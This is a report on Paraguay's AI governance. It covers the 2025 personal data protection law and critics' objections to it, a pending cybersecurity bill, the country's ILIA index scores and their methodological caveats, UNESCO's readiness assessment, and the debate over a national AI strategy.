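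The bill became Law 7593/2025 that November. Mersan explains in *Enactment of the Personal Data Protection Law* that the law prohibits public and private bodies from processing personal data without a valid legal basis, such as informed consent or the fulfilment of a contract. Peralta (2026) reports in *Villate promete firmeza en la reglamentación de los datos personales* that Villate, then still MITIC's minister, confirmed in October 2026 that the law would apply in full from November 2027. That is six and a half years after the deputies filed the bill.

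Using information about identifiable people in an AI system requires a legal basis, whether the purpose is to train a model or to make a decision. The version that the deputies approved in May 2025 also contained principles that directly affect AI. Under purpose limitation, a company that collected customer records for billing can't assume it may train a model on them. Data minimisation means using only the data a task needs, which may conflict with a developer's wish to train a model on everything available. The accuracy principle covers the records behind an automated decision. How far the Senate changed these provisions is unconfirmed.

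Law 7593 is more useful than either AI bill to the woman refused a loan because it has already been enacted. The bank will need a legal basis for using her data, most likely her consent, since she has no loan contract yet. If it relied on a debt she had already repaid, she would have grounds to demand a correction. But a refusal based on accurate data can still be unfair or unexplained. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions, but it is unconfirmed whether Law 7593 contains an equivalent.

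### What the critics wanted changed

The coalition presented its objections to the Senate in July 2025, while the deputies' text could still be amended. Its most serious objection relating to AI was that article 2 excluded data processing for public security, migration, defence and criminal investigation from the law entirely. This exclusion would cover police facial recognition, an area in which TEDIC has been taking legal action since 2018 to obtain public information.

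Some exemption is reasonable, since police can't ask a suspect's consent before opening a file. Coalición de Datos Personales (2025) accepted this and proposed limiting particular rights where necessary and proportionate, while keeping the general principles in force. It also pointed out that the deputies had defined the exclusion by the purpose of the processing without restricting it to public authorities, so a private company could try to use it too. A shopping centre that scans visitors' faces, for instance, might claim to be protecting public security.

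The coalition's second main objection was that the deputies had replaced "proactive responsibility", the GDPR's accountability principle, with "due diligence". Accountability requires an organisation to follow the rules and be able to demonstrate that it does, through records, risk assessments and internal policies. The coalition called this principle fundamental where AI processes personal data. In the loan case, it would require the bank to have documentation ready before anyone complained. Under a general duty of diligence, the applicant or the regulator might first have to find out how the model worked, which is very hard to do from outside.

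TEDIC's *Paraguay needs a robust Personal Data Protection Law* (2025) made similar criticisms and also objected to the bill's rules on how long organisations could keep data. The bill mentioned limits only as part of another principle and set no clear periods. The coalition cited regional practice of about a month for video surveillance records and one to three years for sensitive data. Without firm limits, organisations can accumulate old records that later become AI training data.

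Many AI services run on servers abroad, so the rules on international data transfers also matter. The deputies required safeguards when data went to a country with inadequate protection, but didn't specify who would judge adequacy. They also allowed later regulations to add exceptions, which the coalition considered legally unacceptable because only a law should create exceptions to a fundamental right. The coalition had a similar complaint about data protection officers, the staff who oversee compliance inside an organisation, because the deputies left the rules on who must appoint one to regulations.

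TEDIC also objected to Article 24, which required officials to notify the person concerned, and wait for consent, before they released public information that contained personal data. It feared that this would obstruct requests about contracts, officials and public spending. Journalists asking who sold an algorithm to a ministry could face the same delay. TEDIC thought the renewable three-year term for the new data protection agency's director was too short for independence, and asked for five years.

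It is unconfirmed which of these objections the Senate accepted. If it kept the deputies' choices, much of the law's effect on AI will depend on the regulations. Villate promised in October 2026 to be firm about them, but he lost his post twelve days later.

### The cybersecurity bill

Congress has made less progress on cybersecurity, where Paraguay has a national strategy but no general law. Sosa (2026) reported in *Ley de ciberseguridad* on 18 August 2026 that a bill was still under debate. Deputy Rocío Vallejo said the country needed a legal framework because attackers had already breached state institutions, and she criticised MITIC's apparent lack of interest. The ministry has a stake in the outcome because it runs the national incident response team.

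There have been at least two cybersecurity texts. TEDIC's *Proyecto de Ley de Ciberseguridad y Protección del Ciberespacio Paraguayo* (June 2025) analyses a bill on cybersecurity and the protection of Paraguayan cyberspace. *Anteproyecto de Ley de Ciberseguridad* (Sequera Buzarquis, June 2025) examines a separate preliminary draft. It is unconfirmed which of them, if either, was the bill that Vallejo defended fourteen months later.

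A cybersecurity law could cover some AI risks sooner than an AI law would. An attacker who alters the records behind a public AI system can change its decisions without touching the model, and a ministry can prevent much of this with access controls and incident reporting. The government can already direct ministries to take such measures through the national strategy, but binding duties on private companies, backed by penalties, would generally need a law.

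## How outside assessments scored Paraguay, 2023 to 2026

The Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) has rated Paraguay in all four of its editions. Paraguay came 14th in each of the last three, among the "explorers", the least mature of the index's three groups. UNESCO's readiness assessment, launched in November 2025, gives a diagnosis and recommendations but no score. Both assessments recommended a national AI strategy, which Paraguay still doesn't have.

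### How the ILIA turns data into a score

The index has three dimensions. Enabling factors covers infrastructure, data and human talent. Research, development and adoption includes scientific output, the software sector, and the use of AI by industry, government and the public. Governance covers national strategy and institutions, international engagement, and regulation. Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*, list 23 indicators across these dimensions, many of them averages of narrower measures.

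For statistical measures, such as AI publications per million people, the compilers place each country between the region's lowest and highest values:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

A country can therefore score zero because it ranks last in the region, even if it has some of what the indicator measures, and Paraguay can lose points because the leading country has improved. For many of the governance indicators, the compilers instead check whether a law, strategy or authority exists and award a fixed number of points for each answer.

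Enabling factors make up 40% of the total, research, development and adoption 35%, and governance 25%. For Paraguay in 2025, that gives:

0.40 × 41.94 + 0.35 × 25.63 + 0.25 × 21.81 = 31.20

Paraguay scored 11.78 points below the regional average of 42.98. Governance accounts for 6.4 of those points, even though it has the smallest weight. Research, development and adoption account for another 4.6, and enabling factors for less than one.

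### Why the yearly results don't form a trend

| Edition | Total | Rank | Countries | Enabling factors | Research, development and adoption | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18.82 | 11th | Unconfirmed | 24.35 | 23.79 | 8.33 |
| 2024, as published | 31.05 | 14th | 19 | 34.73 | 34.66 | 20.12 |
| 2024, corrected | 29.31 | 14th | 19 | 34.73 | 29.68 | 20.12 |
| 2025 | 31.20 | 14th | 19 | 41.94 | 25.63 | 21.81 |
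| 2026 | 32.6 | 14th | 20 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Paraguay probably fell from 11th to 14th because the later ranking covered more countries. CENIA surveyed public perceptions of AI in 12 countries for the 2023 edition. If that year's ranking covered the same 12, Paraguay was already next to last.

The twelve-point gain between 2023 and 2024 is also unreliable. Paraguay's 2023 total is the simple average of its three dimension scores, so the compilers must have weighted them equally that year. The later editions' weights would have given the same data 20.15 points instead of 18.82. CEPAL's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (2026) explains that the index also changed focus, with the first edition measuring enabling factors, the second turning towards adoption, and the third emphasising adoption and human capital.

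The compilers then found errors in their 2024 results, which they blamed on manual work in Excel. They had left the conference measures out of the research score and wrongly included research in the score for innovation and development. Because some cells had shifted, they had also divided one country's count of billion-dollar start-ups by another country's population. The corrections lowered Paraguay's 2024 total by 1.74 points. The published figures show a gain of 0.15 points from 2024 to 2025, while the corrected figures show a gain of 1.89. Soto and colleagues warn that even the corrected scores aren't directly comparable, because the indicators also changed.

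Paraguay's score for government adoption of AI fell from 67.59 in 2024 to 24.69 in 2025. This may be because the 2025 edition measures the use and development of AI in public participation, and the compilers found no evidence of either in Paraguay. If the indicator is the average of two zeros for these measures and a digital government score, the digital government score was about 74, higher than the whole indicator a year earlier. Researchers looked for participation projects in case databases, on Google and with ChatGPT, and surveyed contacts in each country. Paraguay wasn't among the nine countries that replied, so the researchers may have missed projects there.

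The compilers changed the method again for the 2026 edition. They added Trinidad and Tobago, included the affordability of paid generative AI tools, and widened the measures of computing capacity and professional skills, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026). Trinidad and Tobago scored 35.5 points and ranked above Paraguay, according to Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial*. Thirteen countries ranked above Paraguay in each year, and one of the thirteen in 2026 was new, so Paraguay must have overtaken at least one country. No 2026 country file for Paraguay is known, and the reasons for the country's 1.4-point gain are unconfirmed.

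The score of 31.20 that Michelena (2026) reported in *Ranking IA* in July 2026 is from the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition came out less than three months later.

Paraguay scored 21.1 points in the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2026 Global Innovation Index and ranked 109th of 139 economies, according to ABC Color's *Paraguay logra en innovación solo 21,1 puntos y ocupa el puesto 109* (2026). The index measures innovation in general, so it supports the ILIA's finding of a weak research base but has no bearing on Paraguay's AI governance.

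### What the 2025 country file shows

Paraguay did best on data, with 51.52 points against a regional average of 47.73. Soto and colleagues credit better availability and governance of data and a greater capacity to use them. Basic connectivity was close to average. About 78% of Paraguayans use the internet, but only 56% of households have a connection and 28% have a computer, so many people presumably depend on their phones. Computing capacity was much weaker, at 13.86 points against an average of 21.31.

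Paraguay came last of the 19 countries in research, development and adoption. It has one AI research centre and spends 0.12% of GDP on research and development. It has 39 software developers per million people, compared with 93 in Peru. Paraguayan internet users made an average of 2.1 visits to AI websites in April 2025, compared with 3.1 for the region. They used AI for much the same purposes as people elsewhere, and text generation accounted for 69% of visits.

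Paraguay's ranking for advanced human talent needs particular caution. The country rose from last place in 2024, with zero points, to fifth in 2025, with just 15.16 points out of 100. ILIA's 2024 country file attributes the zero to the absence of postgraduate AI programmes at accredited universities that also appeared in the QS world ranking. Most of the region scores so low that a few courses can presumably move a small country far up the table.

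### Third in AI regulation without an AI law

Paraguay also ranked third for AI regulation in 2025, although it has no AI law. It scored 50 points, up from zero in 2024, compared with a regional average of 39.47 in 2025.

The indicator concerned risk mitigation in 2024, but the compilers redefined it for 2025. The 2025 version awards 100 points for an AI law, 50 for a bill or draft, and zero for neither. Soto and colleagues state that they don't distinguish between initiatives by content, so a bill to restrict facial recognition would earn the same 50 points as a bill to subsidise it. A bill would also keep earning those points if no committee discussed it.

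Third place was also less exclusive than it sounds. Two countries had AI laws and scored 100, and the regional average implies that eleven others scored 50. Paraguay therefore shared third place with ten countries. (The country file dates the Paraguayan bills to 2023, but the deputies' bill it mentions has a 2025 file number.)

The indicator shows reasonably well whether legislators have taken up AI, but it is a poor measure of how well a country regulates it. It has little influence on the total, as the 50 points contributed only 0.375 of Paraguay's 31.20.

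### Points available on paper

Paraguay scored zero on all three indicators for national vision and institutions: strategy, a dedicated AI institution, and public involvement. The weights show what these zeros cost. Strategy makes up half of its sub-dimension, the sub-dimension makes up half of governance, and governance makes up a quarter of the total. A strategy with full marks would therefore have added 100 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 6.25 points. The same calculation gives the value of the other governance measures:

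| Measure, if it earned full marks | Paraguay's 2025 score | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | 0 | 6.25 |
| Public involvement | 0 | 3.13 |
| Dedicated AI institution | 0 | 3.13 |
| Participation in technical standards | 0 | 2.50 |
| Personal data protection | 0 | 1.50 |
| AI law | 50 | 0.38 |

All six together would have raised Paraguay's score from 31.20 to about 48 points, well above the regional average, without any new engineers or servers. Bringing computing capacity up to the regional average would have added only 0.3 points, and doing the same for human talent 0.6. The cheapest way for a government to improve its rank would be to write documents and send delegates to the international committees that set standards for AI and information security.

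Paraguay could raise its score with an unfunded strategy. Peru's strategy has no budget of its own and no detailed implementation plan, yet it earned 67.59 points. The same score would have added 4.2 points to Paraguay's total. Full marks require more, including a stated budget, an implementation plan, and attention to gender and sustainability. A strategy from the presidency also earns more points than one from a ministry, so a MITIC document would start at a small disadvantage.

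A personal data law earns half of the available 1.5 points, and a data protection authority earns the other half. Paraguay passed its law in November 2025, too late for that year's edition. It is unconfirmed whether the compilers counted the law in 2026. Paraguay's score rose by 1.4 points in that edition, close to the 1.5 available, but the changes in method could have produced the same gain.

If the 2026 edition kept these weights, a strategy that earned full marks would raise Paraguay's score to almost 39 points. Paraguay would then pass Trinidad and Tobago and El Salvador, rank just behind Panama, and leave the group below 35 points, where TeleSemana places it.

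### UNESCO's readiness assessment

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) relies much more on people inside the country. A national team and local consultants run it. According to ILIA's description, public officials complete a questionnaire, and workshops add information from companies and civil society. The questionnaire has five dimensions: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure.

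In Paraguay, the evaluation took place between August and November 2024, at the request of MITIC and the national science council, CONACYT. Maricarmen Sequera of TEDIC led the research team. TEDIC counts more than 50 participating individuals and organisations, and 88 stakeholders in the public consultations, working groups and forums, but does not explain how the two figures overlap. A round table of people from government, business, universities and civil society reviewed each stage. The researchers finished in August 2025 and presented the report on 28 November.

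They found progress in digital infrastructure, cybersecurity, data governance and the digital economy, citing the state cloud, the cybersecurity strategy and a 2022 law on open data in public procurement. They also found weaknesses in personal data protection and AI training, and outdated statistics on technology access and use. Missing statistics also affect the ILIA, which estimates AI use from web traffic and app data because official figures don't exist.

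The main proposals among the report's ten recommendations include a comprehensive data protection law, a national AI strategy drawn up with several sectors, and digital inclusion in rural and indigenous communities, using Guaraní. Most Paraguayans speak Guaraní, an official language alongside Spanish, so an AI service that works only in Spanish would serve part of the population badly. The researchers also called for more research, technical training and up-to-date school curricula. They wanted further debate on the two AI bills with the groups affected, and wanted the bills linked to transparency rules and to assessments of the effects on jobs and surveillance.

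Congress had passed the data protection law by the time of the launch, but little of the credit belongs to the assessment, since the bill dated from 2021. TEDIC had helped to draft and promote the bill, so the recommendation isn't independent support for TEDIC's position. The government was also close to the study, since MITIC had requested it and runs the state cloud that the report praises. The consultations partly offset this lack of independence. The ILIA, which was compiled separately, also found strength in cybersecurity and gaps in data protection, training and strategy.

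The United Nations Development Programme has carried out another assessment, the AI Landscape Assessment (AILA). MITIC announced a presentation of the results, apparently also in November 2025. The findings are unconfirmed.

### Is a strategy on the way?

No national AI strategy is known to have been published in draft, opened to consultation or adopted by December 2026. The ILIA gives partial credit for a strategy in development, so Paraguay's zero in 2025 suggests that the compilers knew of none in preparation. UNESCO's assessment came after that, and TEDIC presented it as a contribution to a national strategy. A year later, on 29 November 2026, CONACYT's head, Benjamín Barán, was still warning of the risks of not having one (Ruiz Díaz, 2026, *Titular del Conacyt*).

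Officials have described a direction for AI policy but have not published a plan. At a closed panel in Panama in 2026, Klaus Pistilli, then MITIC's vice-minister for technology, presented what The Asunción Times' *Reduced Bureaucracy, Faster Services* called Paraguay's "strategic approach" to AI. He spoke of using intelligent systems to reduce bureaucracy and speed up public services.

### Strategy first, or skills and infrastructure first

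Barán's argument starts from cryptocurrency mining, another industry that came to Paraguay for its cheap electricity. He warned that without a strategy and clear rules, the country could again supply the energy, land and water while the knowledge and profits stay elsewhere. The timing strengthens his argument, because ANDE signed its first large contract with an AI data centre in November 2026, and a government has the most bargaining power before signing such a contract. It could ask for local training, computing time for universities or a higher tariff, but it must first decide what it wants.

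A strategy would also settle who is responsible for what. MITIC controls the state's technology purchases, CONACYT funds research, ANDE sells electricity, and other bodies run training. Soto and colleagues name three priorities for Paraguay and put a strategy, with an institution and public participation, ahead of infrastructure and training.

The government under Peña put more emphasis on investment and skills. In September 2026, Peña told a technology forum with Taiwan that clean energy and a young population could attract investment and better jobs, according to La Nación's *Peña sobre la IA* (2026). In La Nación's *Nuestro país apunta a fortalecer su presencia internacional mediante un salto tecnológico* (2026), Gustavo Villate, then MITIC's minister, similarly described building technical capacity and selling services abroad. Sinafocal, the state job training system, has promoted AI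 training as a route to employment, according to La Nación's *Paraguay apuesta por la formación en inteligencia artificial para impulsar el empleo* (2026). None of them is known to have argued against a strategy.

There is still a serious case for starting with skills. A country with one AI research centre has few people who could write a good strategy, and fewer who could carry it out. Engineers take years to train, so waiting for a strategy before training them would prolong the shortage. A strategy may not bring funding either, since only Brazil and Colombia in the region have a budget to carry out theirs, according to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026).

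Paraguay's record raises doubts about both positions. The Digital Agenda has spent its money slowly, which shows that a funded plan does not guarantee results. MITIC also awarded none of the technology scholarships it had planned for 2025, which gives little reason to think the state delivers faster when it goes straight to training.

Training and connectivity don't need to wait for a strategy, because almost any sensible plan would include them. A poor data centre contract, however, may bind the country for years, and training more people would not undo it. Barán's case is therefore strongest for electricity and investment, where a short document with terms for investors, a responsible body and a budget would be more useful than a long list of goals. The document would also have to survive changes of government, which TeleSemana lists among the conclusions of the 2026 index. Paraguay replaced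 its president that November, and the ministry most likely to draft the strategy has only an interim head.
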